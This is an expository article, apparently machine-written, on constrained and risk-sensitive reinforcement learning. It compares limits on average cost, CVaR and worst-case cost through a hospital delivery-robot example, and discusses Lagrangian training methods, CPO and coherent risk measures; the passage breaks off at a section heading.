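# Risk-sensitive and risk-neutral reinforcement learning under a safety budget: when optimising for the worst case changes what an agent does

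## Sequential decisions, safety budgets and measures of risk

Reinforcement learning is a way of building a controller by trial and error. A program, called the agent, observes the current situation, takes an action and receives a number that scores the result. Over many attempts, it adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score. *Reinforcement Learning* (Buffet, Pietquin and Weng, 2020) lists backgammon, helicopter aerobatics and driving among the uses. Where a controller could hurt people or wreck equipment, designers often add a second number that measures harm and set a limit on it. The limit can apply to the average across runs, to the bad runs or to every run, and this choice can change what the agent does.

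### A delivery robot and its budget

A robot carries medicines round a hospital. At each second it is in some *state* (its position, its battery level and where nearby people are) and takes an *action*, such as moving forward or waiting. The next state depends on the current state, the action and chance, since a door may open or a visitor may step back. This set-up is called a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to work out the probability of each possible next state. One shift, from leaving the charging dock to returning to it, is an *episode*.

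A *policy* is the rule by which the robot chooses its action from what it knows. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) starts from the most general kind, which uses the whole history of states and actions to assign a probability to each available action. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, and a deterministic one always takes the same action in that state. Simple policies are easier to store and to explain to the people who work beside the robot. They also lose nothing if only average reward matters, because some deterministic policy is then always optimal, as Buffet and colleagues note. This may not hold when there is a safety limit, and under one of the limits below, the best policy chooses between two actions at random, with unequal probabilities.

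Each step yields a *reward* $r_t$, here one point per delivery, and a *cost* $c_t \ge 0$, here one unit for each second that the robot spends within half a metre of a person. Over an episode of $T$ steps these add up to the *return* and the *episode cost*:

$$R=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t, \qquad C=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t .$$

The *budget* $d$ is the limit on episode cost. Textbooks often discount later steps, so a reward counts for less the later it arrives. Plain totals make more sense for harm, because the hundredth near-collision is as bad as the first. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses plain totals to evaluate trained agents, although the training methods discount.

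*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for keeping two totals instead of subtracting a penalty for harm from the reward. With a penalty of 100 for a collision, an agent may still choose to collide if it expects more reward elsewhere. A small example shows a second problem with penalties. Suppose the robot has learned three behaviours and, for simplicity, that each gives the same totals on every shift.

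| Behaviour | Return | Episode cost |
|---|---|---|
| A: service tunnel, hardly anyone about | 10 | 0 |
| B: main corridor, always crowded | 40 | 100 |
| C: back corridor, a few people | 15 | 20 |

With a penalty of λ per unit of cost, A scores 10, B scores 40 − 100λ and C scores 15 − 20λ. B scores highest when λ is below 0.3 and A scores highest when it is above 0.3, so no value of λ makes C the best choice. (C beats A only when λ is below 0.25, and there B beats both.) Yet C is a sensible choice under a budget of 25, because it is the only one of the three that makes more than ten deliveries and stays within the limit.

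### Five summaries of an uncertain cost

In practice, episode cost varies from shift to shift, so comparing it with the budget requires first summarising its distribution as a single number. A *risk measure* is any such summary. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) counts the five below among the standard ones. An example from Tetteh and Fleming helps to tell them apart. In it, a policy has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten.

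The *average*, $\mathbb{E}[C]$, weights each possible cost by its probability. It is the long-run harm per episode, which is 10 for this policy. A way of judging policies is *risk-neutral* if it uses only averages and *risk-sensitive* if it gives bad outcomes extra weight.

*Value at risk* (VaR) marks the edge of the worst fraction α of episodes:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C)=\inf\{x : \mathbb{P}(C>x)\le\alpha\}.$$

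Value at risk (VaR) at level α is the smallest cost that at most a fraction α of episodes exceed. Requiring VaR to be within the budget is therefore the same as requiring the chance of going over budget to be at most α, which is a *chance constraint*. For the illustrative policy, VaR at α = 0.1 is zero, since exactly 10% of episodes have a cost above zero. If one more episode in the hundred went wrong, VaR would jump to 100.

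*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average over the worst fraction itself:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(C)\,du .$$

With 100 test episodes and α = 0.1, CVaR is the average cost of the ten most costly episodes. For the illustrative policy that is 100, four times the budget of 25 that Tetteh and Fleming use in their experiments. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search*, Prashanth and Fu (2022) write CVaR as the average of all outcomes at or beyond VaR. This agrees with the integral when costs vary continuously, but not here. VaR is zero and no episode costs less than zero, so their formula averages every episode and gives 10 instead of 100.

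The *worst case* is the lowest ceiling that the cost exceeds with probability zero:

$$\operatorname{ess\,sup} C=\inf\{b : \mathbb{P}(C>b)=0\}.$$

It is again 100 for this policy, and it would still be 100 if the bad episodes were one in a million.

*Entropic risk* averages an exponential of the outcome and then takes the logarithm to get back to the original units. For returns and for costs respectively it is

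$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{-\beta R}\right], \qquad \frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{\beta C}\right], \qquad \beta>0 .$$

The exponential gives extra weight to large losses, and β sets how much. The measure tends to the average as β shrinks to zero and to the worst case as β grows without limit (*Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, 2025). For the illustrative policy, it is about 15.9 at β = 0.01, 77 at β = 0.1 and 97.7 at β = 1. For small β, it is close to the average plus β/2 times the variance. Awkwardly, β depends on the units of cost, so anyone who counts cost in half-seconds instead of seconds has to halve β to get the same ranking of policies.

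A more serious problem is that the VaR of a combined cost can exceed the sum of the separate VaRs. Suppose two robots work independently, each with an 8% chance of an episode that costs 100. At α = 0.1 each has a VaR of zero, but the chance that at least one has a bad episode is about 15%, so the VaR of their combined cost is 100. This cannot happen with CVaR, because the CVaR of a sum is never more than the sum of the CVaRs. VaR also does not reflect how bad the tail is. In Poole and Mackworth's textbook section *12.2 One-Off Decisions*, a delivery robot may slip and fall down the stairs. It can go the long way round, which makes a fall less likely, or wear pads, which make a fall less severe. As long as it falls in fewer than one episode in ten, neither precaution changes VaR at α = 0.1, but both lower CVaR.

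Grand-Clément presents a result under which most of these measures equal the highest average cost an adversary could produce by changing the probabilities of the possible outcomes. The measures differ in how freely the adversary may change them. If the adversary can change nothing, the result is the ordinary average. If no outcome may become more than 1/α times as likely as it really is, the result is CVaR. In the illustration, a tenfold increase makes the bad tenth of outcomes certain, so CVaR is 100. For entropic risk, the adversary may choose any probabilities for the possible outcomes, but a penalty that grows with their distance from the true ones is subtracted from the average cost. With no limit and no penalty, the result is the worst case.

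CVaR formulas for returns use the lower tail of the distribution, because the worst returns are the lowest, while formulas for costs use the upper tail. The meaning of α also varies, and it sometimes denotes the share of episodes outside the tail. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) defines CVaR over the worst (1 − α) fraction, so its α = 0.9 corresponds to α = 0.1 here. Below, α = 0.1 always means the worst 10%. CVaR is also called expected shortfall, average value at risk, tail value at risk and superquantile.

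### Risk in the objective and risk in the constraint

A designer can put a risk measure in either the *objective* or the *constraint*. Prashanth and Fu illustrate the difference with a commuter who has an important early meeting. The commuter might choose the route with the smallest risk-adjusted travel time, which puts risk in the objective, or might minimise average travel time among routes that take under an hour on at least 99% of days, which puts risk in the constraint. The constraint is more practical in one respect, because a commuter can understand a one-hour limit but usually can't interpret a value of β.

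Return and harm are separate totals, so caution about return protects people only to the extent that harming them also lowers the return. Suppose the hospital gave the robot the most cautious objective possible, maximising its worst-case return, with no limit on cost. The robot would run B on every shift, because B never makes fewer than 40 deliveries and the harm it does counts only towards cost.

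What follows therefore concerns mainly the constraint. The objective stays the average return, and the designer chooses among three limits on episode cost:

$$\mathbb{E}[C]\le d, \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}(C)\le d, \qquad \mathbb{P}(C\le d)=1 .$$

The first limit gives a standard *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). Tetteh and Fleming call a policy that meets the second limit *tail-safe*. The third is a *hard budget*, which is in effect a limit on the worst case. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven formulations, including the first and third limits. Several of the seven limit harm at each step instead of over the episode.

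### Three limits, three answers

In this example, the hospital robot has a budget of 25 and draws one of its three behaviours at random at the start of each shift, with whatever probabilities are best.

Under the average limit, the agent should run B in a quarter of episodes and A in the rest. Compared with A, B gains 30 deliveries for 100 units of cost, or 0.3 per unit, while C gains 5 for 20, or 0.25 per unit, so the agent should use the whole allowance on B. The average return is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 40 = 17.5, and the average cost is exactly 25. However, three-quarters of episodes have zero cost and the rest have a cost of 100, so the worst tenth all use B and CVaR is 100.

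Under the CVaR limit that mixture is out. Behaviour C on its own has a CVaR of 20, which leaves a little room. If B takes up a share $b$ of episodes, and $b$ is below a tenth, the worst tenth consists of all the B episodes topped up with C:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}=\frac{100\,b+20\,(0.1-b)}{0.1}=20+800\,b .$$

Setting this equal to 25 gives $b$ = 0.00625. The robot almost always runs C and runs B in one episode in 160, for a return of about 15.16.

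A hard budget rules out B, however rarely the robot would use it. C has the higher return of the two remaining options, so the robot runs C on every shift.

| Limit of 25 on | Behaviour | Return | Average cost | CVaR at 0.1 | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the average | 75% A, 25% B | 17.5 | 25 | 100 | 100 |
| CVaR at 0.1 | 99.375% C, 0.625% B | 15.16 | 20.5 | 25 | 100 |
| every episode | C | 15 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

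At 40 shifts a day, the robot takes the crowded corridor about ten times a day under the first policy, about once every four days under the second, and never under the third. Moving from the first policy to the third reduces the return by 2.5 deliveries a shift, or about 14%, and nearly all of that loss comes from switching from the average to CVaR.

A VaR limit at α = 0.1 would allow B in 10% of episodes, with C in the rest. This policy again has a return of 17.5, but its average cost is 28, so it would violate even the limit on average cost. Under an entropic limit, the share of B allowed in the mix with C depends on β, and is about 4.2% at β = 0.01 but only 0.02% at β = 0.1.

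*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its constraint on expected cost does not guarantee that every run stays within the budget. The paper also proves that its method respects the constraint "with high probability". This means that, with high probability over the randomness in the learning process, every policy the method selects has an *average* cost within the limit. The probability does not refer to individual episodes. The coin-tossing robot above would satisfy the guarantee even though it runs at four times the budget in a quarter of its shifts.

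If the budget is raised to 100, all three limits permit B on every shift, and the three rules select the same policy because B has the highest return. At a budget of zero they also agree, on A. At exactly 20, the CVaR limit and the hard budget both select C, while the average limit still mixes A and B. Whether limiting the worst episodes changes what the agent does therefore depends on the budget, the behaviours available and how each behaviour's harm is spread across episodes. In real tasks it may also depend on whether the robot can switch behaviour partway through a shift as harm accumulates, and on whether anyone has seen enough bad episodes to know how harmful they are.

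## The case for limiting average harm

Most research on safe reinforcement learning limits average cost. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) argue for a stricter limit in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, but they still call the constrained Markov decision process, which limits average cost, the standard way to build constraints into reinforcement learning. The case for limiting the average is partly about what the operator of many robots, vehicles or treatments should care about, and partly practical, because problems stated in averages are much easier to solve.

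### Large numbers and correct prices

An operator who runs many episodes is responsible for their total harm. Suppose the hospital robot follows the policy that was best under the average limit, which has a cost of 100 in a quarter of shifts and zero in the rest. One shift is hard to predict, but 40 shifts a day add up to 14,600 a year. If the shifts are independent, the average cost per shift will be between about 24.3 and 25.7 in 95 years out of 100, so the spread between shifts hardly matters over a year.

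*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) proves a related result for agents that keep adjusting their penalties while they operate. Under the paper's assumptions, the actual average harm from such an agent, and not only the expected average, meets the limit with probability one. This holds over an endless run, so it does not guarantee that the agent will meet the limit in any particular week.

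The argument from large numbers weakens when episodes go wrong together. If every pair of shifts had a correlation of 0.01, perhaps because all the robots run the same software, the standard deviation of the yearly average would be at least 4.3, however many shifts there were. The argument also weakens when the worst events are very rare. A disaster that costs a million units and has a one-in-100,000 chance of happening on each shift adds 10 to the average cost per shift. Yet about 86% of years would have no disaster, and in the other years disasters would add at least 68 per shift.

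One argument for limiting average harm is that the harm scores should already reflect how bad each outcome is. Suppose the hospital decides that a broken hip is as bad as 500 seconds of crowding people, and gives it a harm score of 500. Route X causes 8 units of harm on every shift. Route Y causes none on 99% of shifts and breaks a hip on the other 1%, so it averages 5. A CVaR limit of 25 permits X and rules out Y, because the worst tenth of Y's shifts average 50. But over a year X causes 116,800 units of harm and Y only 73,000. The score of 500 already included the severity of a broken hip, and the CVaR limit counted it again. Y does break 146 hips a year. If that is unacceptable, then 500 was too low, and on the risk-neutral view the remedy is to raise it. In expected-utility theory, too, attitudes to risk go into the numbers assigned to outcomes, and after that only the average matters.

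This is a good argument if each harm is scored by its severity, but often it isn't. In the simulated running tasks that Tetteh and Fleming use, a step scores one if the robot exceeds its speed limit and zero otherwise, so a slight excess counts as much as a large one. The argument also requires harms to add up, so that ten injuries on one shift are exactly ten times as bad as one. If the hospital can treat only two casualties at a time, ten at once may be more than ten times as bad.

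The hospital would not need a safety budget if it could also say how many deliveries would outweigh a broken hip, but people may find it easier to compare harms with each other than with deliveries. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, a 2020 blog post, argues more broadly that most problems are easiest to specify with several objectives.

### Why the current state is enough

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Let $q_t(s,a)$ be the share of episodes in which the agent is in state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$. Then

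$$\mathbb{E}[C]=\sum_{t}\sum_{s,a} q_t(s,a)\,c(s,a),$$

and the same formula with $r$ in place of $c$ gives the average return. The numbers $q_t(s,a)$ make up the policy's *occupancy measure*. Two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same average return and the same average cost.

It follows that an agent gains nothing by remembering its past. Take any policy that uses memory, work out its occupancy measure, and build a new policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$ with probability

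$$\pi_t(a\mid s)=\frac{q_t(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}q_t(s,a')} .$$

Suppose the original robot is at a certain junction at step 30 in 40% of shifts, and turns into the main corridor there in 10% of all shifts. At that junction and step, the new robot turns into the corridor with probability 1/4, whatever happened earlier in the shift. It takes every action in every state as often as the original did, so both averages stay the same, although the spread of episode costs may change. Moghimi and Ávila Pires use a theorem from Eitan Altman's 1999 book on CMDPs to show that an optimal policy without memory exists. They contrast this with problems in which the designer wants to maximise the average of some other function of the total, where policies without memory are generally enough only if the function is exponential.

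Finding the best policy now means finding the best occupancy measure. With $\mu(s)$ for the probability of starting in state $s$ and $P(s\mid s',a')$ for the probability of moving there from $s'$ after action $a'$, the problem is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_{t,s,a} q_t(s,a)\,r(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{t,s,a} q_t(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le d,\\
& \sum_a q_0(s,a)=\mu(s),\\
& \sum_a q_t(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,q_{t-1}(s',a')\quad (t\ge 1),\\
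& q_t(s,a)\ge 0 .
\end{aligned}
$$

The two equations, which *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) sets out in this form, require the agent to be in a state exactly as often as it starts or arrives there. Every line is linear in $q$, so this is a linear program, which standard software can solve efficiently. With 100 positions, four actions and 50 steps, the program has 20,000 unknowns, whereas checking every deterministic policy would mean checking $4^{5000}$ policies.

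Some risk-sensitive problems are much harder. An earlier survey, *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Prashanth and Fu, 2018), reports that finding the best trade-off between the mean and variance of the return is NP-hard, even when the transition probabilities are known. Unless P equals NP, no efficient method solves every such problem.

### Why the best policy may toss a coin

The possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces, and each corner of the solid corresponds to a deterministic policy. A linear objective always reaches its maximum at some corner, which is why a deterministic policy is enough when only reward matters. The cost limit slices through the solid. The best remaining point may then be in the middle of an edge, where the slice cuts it, and an edge joins two corners. In that case the optimal policy mixes two deterministic policies, one with an average cost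 $C_1$ below the budget and one with an average cost $C_2$ above it. The costlier policy's share is

$$w=\frac{d-C_1}{C_2-C_1},$$

which for the hospital robot's two policies, with costs of 0 and 100, is a quarter.

Each further constraint can add one more policy to the mixture. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) proves this for long-run averages in its own setting, and shows that a single random draw at the start is enough. *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* shows that an agent with K constraints on long-run averages can instead randomise between actions, and never needs to do so in more than K states. With one constraint, it can avoid randomness by rotating between actions in a fixed pattern.

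How the agent mixes behaviours doesn't affect the averages, but it can greatly affect the worst episodes. Suppose a shift includes 100 corridor crossings, each with a short route that causes one unit of harm and a long route that causes none. The budget is again 25. If the robot chooses at random once per shift, and takes the short route at every crossing in a quarter of shifts, CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100. If it chooses at random at each crossing, with the same one-in-four chance of the short route, CVaR is about 33. If it takes the short route at every fourth crossing, every shift causes exactly 25 units of harm. All three methods satisfy the average limit with the same average return, so a designer can remove the bad tail without lowering that return. This doesn't work if the robot has to commit to one behaviour for the whole shift, or if the harm comes in a single large event.

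### How the price of harm rises and falls

The linear program requires a list of all states and the transition probabilities, and a robot that learns from camera images has neither. The *Lagrangian method* needs only experience. It sets a price λ, the Lagrange multiplier, on each unit of cost, and uses the penalised objective

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C]-d).$$

Training repeats four steps:

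1. Run the current policy for a number of episodes and record the rewards and costs.
2. Use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to improve the policy, with $r_t-\lambda c_t$ as the reward.
3. Calculate the average episode cost $\hat C$ and compare it with the budget.
4. Replace λ with $\max(0,\ \lambda+\eta(\hat C-d))$, where η sets the size of the adjustment.

*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) starts λ, the weight on harm, at 1 and sets η to 0.035. Under this formula, an average harm of 60 against a budget of 25 raises λ from 1 to 2.225, so the agent will give up more reward to avoid harm. If the average harm then falls to 10, λ drops to 1.7. λ cannot go below zero, because a negative weight would reward the agent for doing harm.

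*Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) shows theoretically that there is no "duality gap" for total expected cost. If one finds the best penalised score at each penalty weight, the lowest of these scores equals the best return possible within the budget.

However, finding the right penalty weight λ may not give the agent the right policy. At λ = 0.3, the hospital robot's tunnel policy A and crowded-corridor policy B score the same, and so does any mixture of them. If training starts at λ = 0.01 with η = 0.001, and the agent finds the best policy for the current λ in each round, it chooses B until λ passes 0.3 and soon settles into a cycle of three rounds of A and one of B. Over a whole cycle, A and B are mixed in exactly the optimal proportions. But an engineer who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets either A or B on its own, and B is far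 over budget.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible in a third place between them. Choosing at random with equal probabilities is optimal, but no fixed set of multipliers ensures that the robot learns to do so. To fix this, they make the multipliers an input to the policy and keep updating the multipliers after training. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) instead keeps the policies from all rounds and draws one at random at the start. This gives the right averages but, as with the corridor crossings, can concentrate the harm in a few episodes.

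Even when one policy would be enough, the penalty weight on harm (the Lagrange multiplier) tends to overshoot. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) trace this to the update rule, which sums past violations. The weight keeps rising as long as harm is over budget, even if harm is already falling. It therefore peaks just as harm returns to the budget, and pushes harm further down than necessary. Their rule keeps this sum, the integral term, and adds a proportional term for the size of the current violation and a derivative term for how fast harm is changing. Engineers call this combination PID control.

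These swings can go unnoticed if unused budget in some rounds offsets violations in others. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) counts violations without this offsetting and finds that the ordinary method keeps accumulating them, while a modified version stabilises. Damping the swings does not guarantee a good policy. In an experiment in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), PID control removed most of the oscillation but ended with a return well below the best possible.

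### From constrained policy optimisation to current practice

In 2017 the Lagrangian method was the baseline to beat. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted every policy during training to stay close to the budget, and not only the final one. At each update, their method (CPO) looks at policies close to the current one and picks the one with the highest estimated return among those whose estimated average cost is within the budget. It calculates a new multiplier each time instead of adjusting the old one. They prove that the new policy's average discounted cost is at most

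$$d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where δ limits how far the policy can move, γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from choosing one action by the new policy instead of the old. This is a weak guarantee at typical settings. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted excess is about 1,400ε.

CPO did better in experiments than this bound suggests. It kept cost close to the limit on simulated robots, while the Lagrangian baseline often over- or under-corrected. For example, when a four-legged robot learned to run, its cost rose faster than the multiplier could respond. Fixed penalties did worse still. On the same task, a penalty of 1 per unit of cost led to huge costs, and with a penalty of 5 the robot earned no reward.

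Stooke and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison in which basic Lagrangian algorithms matched or outperformed CPO. CPO now serves mainly as a starting point for newer methods, such as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026). Moghimi and Ávila Pires call methods with adaptive multipliers the most common approach to CMDPs, and Spoor and colleagues say that these usually use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each policy update small. These methods update the multiplier with either the plain rule above or a PID rule, often without the derivative term.

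Spoor and colleagues compared these two rules with fixed multipliers in 2,480 training runs on eight simulated tasks, and none of the three was best on every task. On a navigation task with a budget of 10, the plain rule finished with an average cost of 9.1 and a return of 6.6, while the PID rule had a cost of 27.5 and a return of 22.3. On a button-pressing task with a budget of 25, the PID rule's average cost over ten runs was 24.85, with a standard deviation of 8.4, so at least one run must have ended over budget. This matters because a company deploys the policy from a single run.

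Tuning is also difficult. According to *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation for the OmniSafe software used in these experiments, a high starting multiplier or a large η can leave the agent with little reward, and low values can lead to violations. Researchers are still working on the update rule. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) estimates the disturbances that push cost away from its target and corrects for them, and includes the plain and PID rules as special cases. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles limits that apply state by state by learning a separate multiplier for each state.

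### Rare catastrophe and excess caution

The main objection to average limits applies even to an optimal policy, so better training does not answer it. Moghimi and Ávila Pires point out that such a policy may combine rare catastrophic behaviour with excessive caution the rest of the time. This follows from the geometry above, since the two policies at the ends of an edge can be very different. Zhang and Sjölund (2023), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-free Policy via Convex Optimization*, add that training on average cost favours a policy with a slightly lower average even if its costs vary far more. Tetteh and Fleming note that the multiplier responds only to the average, so it does not help.

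One reply is to tighten the budget. Cost is never negative, so CVaR at α = 0.1 can't be more than ten times the average, and an average limit of 2.5 guarantees a CVaR of at most 25. But the hospital robot would then use the tunnel on 39 shifts out of 40 and the crowded corridor on the other, for a return of 10.75, well below the 15.16 possible under a direct CVaR limit. It would also use the crowded corridor four times as often as it would under that limit. Tightening the budget shrinks the catastrophic part of the mixture but doesn't remove it unless the budget is zero.

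A tighter budget is more useful as a margin for error in training. Spoor and colleagues raise this possibility because individual runs often miss the limit. Achiam and colleagues built in such a margin by adding the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost. In trials, tighter budgets have succeeded in simulated running tasks but failed in crowded navigation.

Giving severe harm more weight fits the risk-neutral view better, because on that view a bad mixture is a sign that the weights were wrong. If each second in the crowded corridor counted as 8.2 units instead of one, an average limit of 25 would produce the same policy as the CVaR limit. But the figure of 8.2 comes from solving the CVaR problem first, and it would change with the budget or the available routes.

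A higher penalty also works only for harm that can be identified from the current state and action. A fall down the stairs, for example, can have its own penalty. But a hundred seconds of crowding add up to the same total penalty whether they all happen on one shift or on a hundred separate shifts. To penalise the hundredth second of a shift more than the first, the designer has to include the running total of crowding in the state.

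The designer can also add a constraint, such as an average of at most one collision per 10,000 shifts. The problem is still a linear program, with one more constraint and one more multiplier to learn. The agent can no longer offset a collision by avoiding minor violations, as it could when both counted toward the same budget. The new constraint still permits some collisions, and it doesn't limit how bad each one is unless the designer sets separate limits for different severities. It also covers only the events the designer thought to name. A limit on the share of shifts that go over budget would be more general, and that share is also an average. But the agent can't tell when a shift is about to go over budget unless it knows how much of the budget it has already used.

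## The case for limiting the worst fraction of outcomes

Supporters of a limit on the worst outcomes object to letting good episodes offset bad ones. Quiet shifts do not help a visitor who was hurt on a crowded one. *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) argues that an average does not capture the tail of the distribution, where the damage may be irrecoverable. Ghosh and Moharrami (2025), in *Online Learning in Risk Sensitive constrained MDP*, point to fields such as healthcare, where even one catastrophe is unacceptable. Taken literally, this supports a hard budget. A CVaR limit is more moderate, since it allows some shifts to go badly but restricts how bad those shifts are on average.

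### Who bears a bad run

The argument from large numbers assumes that the robot keeps working after a bad shift. If each shift carries a 1% chance of a fall that destroys the robot, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 shifts. Someone who favours optimising the average can count the lost deliveries as part of the damage from a fall, which is a fair reply for the owner's losses. The reply is less convincing for injuries to visitors, because fewer injuries next month do not help the person already hurt.

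Operators also differ in how many shifts they run. Suppose a small clinic hires the hospital robot for 12 shifts, and the robot follows the policy that was best under the average limit. That policy has a cost of 100 in a quarter of shifts and zero in the rest. The clinic has about a 35% chance of averaging more than the budget of 25 per shift, and about a 5% chance of averaging at least 50. The manufacturer, with thousands of robots in service, sees an average very close to 25 and can truthfully tell every clinic that the robot keeps to its budget on average.

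A CVaR limit on each shift also protects the clinic over the whole hire, because the CVaR of a sum is never more than the sum of the CVaRs. If the limit is 25 at α = 0.1, the tenth of clinics with the most total harm average at most 25 units of harm per shift. This holds even if the shifts go wrong together, which is when the argument from large numbers fails. An average limit doesn't give this protection, since it treats a policy that causes 10 units of harm on every shift and one that causes 100 on a tenth of shifts as equally harmful.

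### From exponential utility to coherent measures

In *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972), Howard and Matheson scored a policy by its certain equivalent, the guaranteed amount that a decision maker would accept in place of the uncertain total. They assumed constant risk sensitivity, meaning that the decision maker's caution does not depend on what has already happened. This assumption leads to an exponential utility function, which makes the certain equivalent the entropic risk measure.

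The exponential is convenient because it turns sums into products. If the robot has already caused $c_0$ units of harm and will cause a further $C'$, then

$$e^{\beta(c_0+C')}=e^{\beta c_0}\,e^{\beta C'} .$$

The harm so far multiplies the score of every remaining option by the same factor, so it doesn't change which option is best, and the agent doesn't need to remember it. This let Howard and Matheson adapt the standard step-by-step methods for solving Markov decision processes.

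A single limit on entropic risk also bounds the probability of every high cost. If the entropic risk of $C$ is at most $d$, the chance of a cost of $x$ or more is at most $e^{\beta(d-x)}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a budget of $d = 25$, a cost of 100 or more occurs in fewer than 0.06% of shifts.

Finance took another route. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, asked what properties a risk measure ought to have, and called a measure coherent if it had four of them. Applied to harm, they are:

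- If one policy does at least as much harm as another in every outcome, its risk is at least as high.
- Adding 5 units of harm to every outcome raises the risk by 5.
- Doubling every harm doubles the risk.
- The risk of two harms together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

CVaR has all four properties. VaR lacks the last one, as the example of the two robots with an 8% chance of a bad episode showed. Entropic risk lacks the doubling property. At β = 0.01, it is 15.9 for a 10% chance of a cost of 100, but 49.4, more than twice as much, for a 10% chance of a cost of 200.

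The plain average and the worst case are also coherent, so coherence is a reason to prefer CVaR to VaR but does not settle the argument with the risk-neutral side. *Simulation of Coherent Risk Measures Based on Generalized Scenarios* describes a coherent measure as the highest expected loss across several probability distributions. The plain average uses only one distribution, so the two sides disagree about how many others a careful operator should consider.

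### CVaR as an average above a threshold

CVaR looks awkward to optimise, because its definition depends on VaR, which can jump when the policy changes slightly. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a formula that avoids this problem:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_z\left\{z+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-z)^+\big]\right\}.$$

Here $z$ is a threshold, and the excess $(C-z)^+$ is the amount by which the cost $C$ exceeds it. Episodes with a cost below the threshold have an excess of zero.

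The formula works because the sum is lowest when $z$ equals VaR, and its value there is CVaR. Raising $z$ by a small amount $h$ raises the first term by $h$. It also reduces the excess of every episode above the threshold by $h$, so the second term falls by $h$ times $\mathbb{P}(C>z)/\alpha$. The sum therefore falls while more than a fraction α of episodes exceed the threshold, and rises once fewer do. At VaR, dividing the average excess over all episodes by α gives the average excess among the worst fraction α. Adding VaR gives the average cost of those episodes, which is CVaR.

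Suppose a policy costs 10 on 80% of shifts, 30 on 15% and 100 on 5%. At α = 0.1, a threshold of 10 gives 85, a threshold of 50 gives 75, and a threshold of 30 gives the minimum, 65. Averaging the worst tenth of shifts directly also gives 65, since half of them cost 100 and the other half cost 30. The original proof assumed that costs vary continuously. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the theory to distributions with jumps, such as this one or any list of test episodes.

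At a fixed threshold, requiring the expression in braces to be at most $d$ is the same as requiring

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(C-z)^+\big]\le\alpha\,(d-z),$$

which is again a limit on an average. If a policy satisfies it at any threshold, the CVaR of that policy is within the budget, because the expression in braces is never less than CVaR. The designer can then search for the threshold that leaves the agent the most room. For the hospital robot, with a budget of 25 and α = 0.1, the results are as follows.

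| Threshold | Permitted average excess | Best policy | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 97.5% A, 2.5% B | 10.75 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 86.7% A, 13.3% C | 10.67 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 85% A, 15% C | 10.75 |
| 15 | 1.0 | 80% A, 20% C | 11.00 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 99.375% C, 0.625% B | 15.16 |
| 25 | 0 | C | 15.00 |

A threshold of zero gives the tightened average limit of 2.5. A threshold of 25 allows no excess over the budget, so it gives the hard budget. The CVaR limit allows any threshold, and the best one here is 20.

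For an investor choosing a portfolio, this search is often easy. If losses are convex in the amounts invested, the investor can optimise the amounts and the threshold together without getting stuck at a local optimum, and with sampled scenarios the problem can become a linear program. The hospital robot's search is harder because its return dips as the threshold rises from zero. A method that starts at zero and takes only small steps that improve the return will stay at 10.75 and never reach the policy worth 15.16.

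### Distrust of the model

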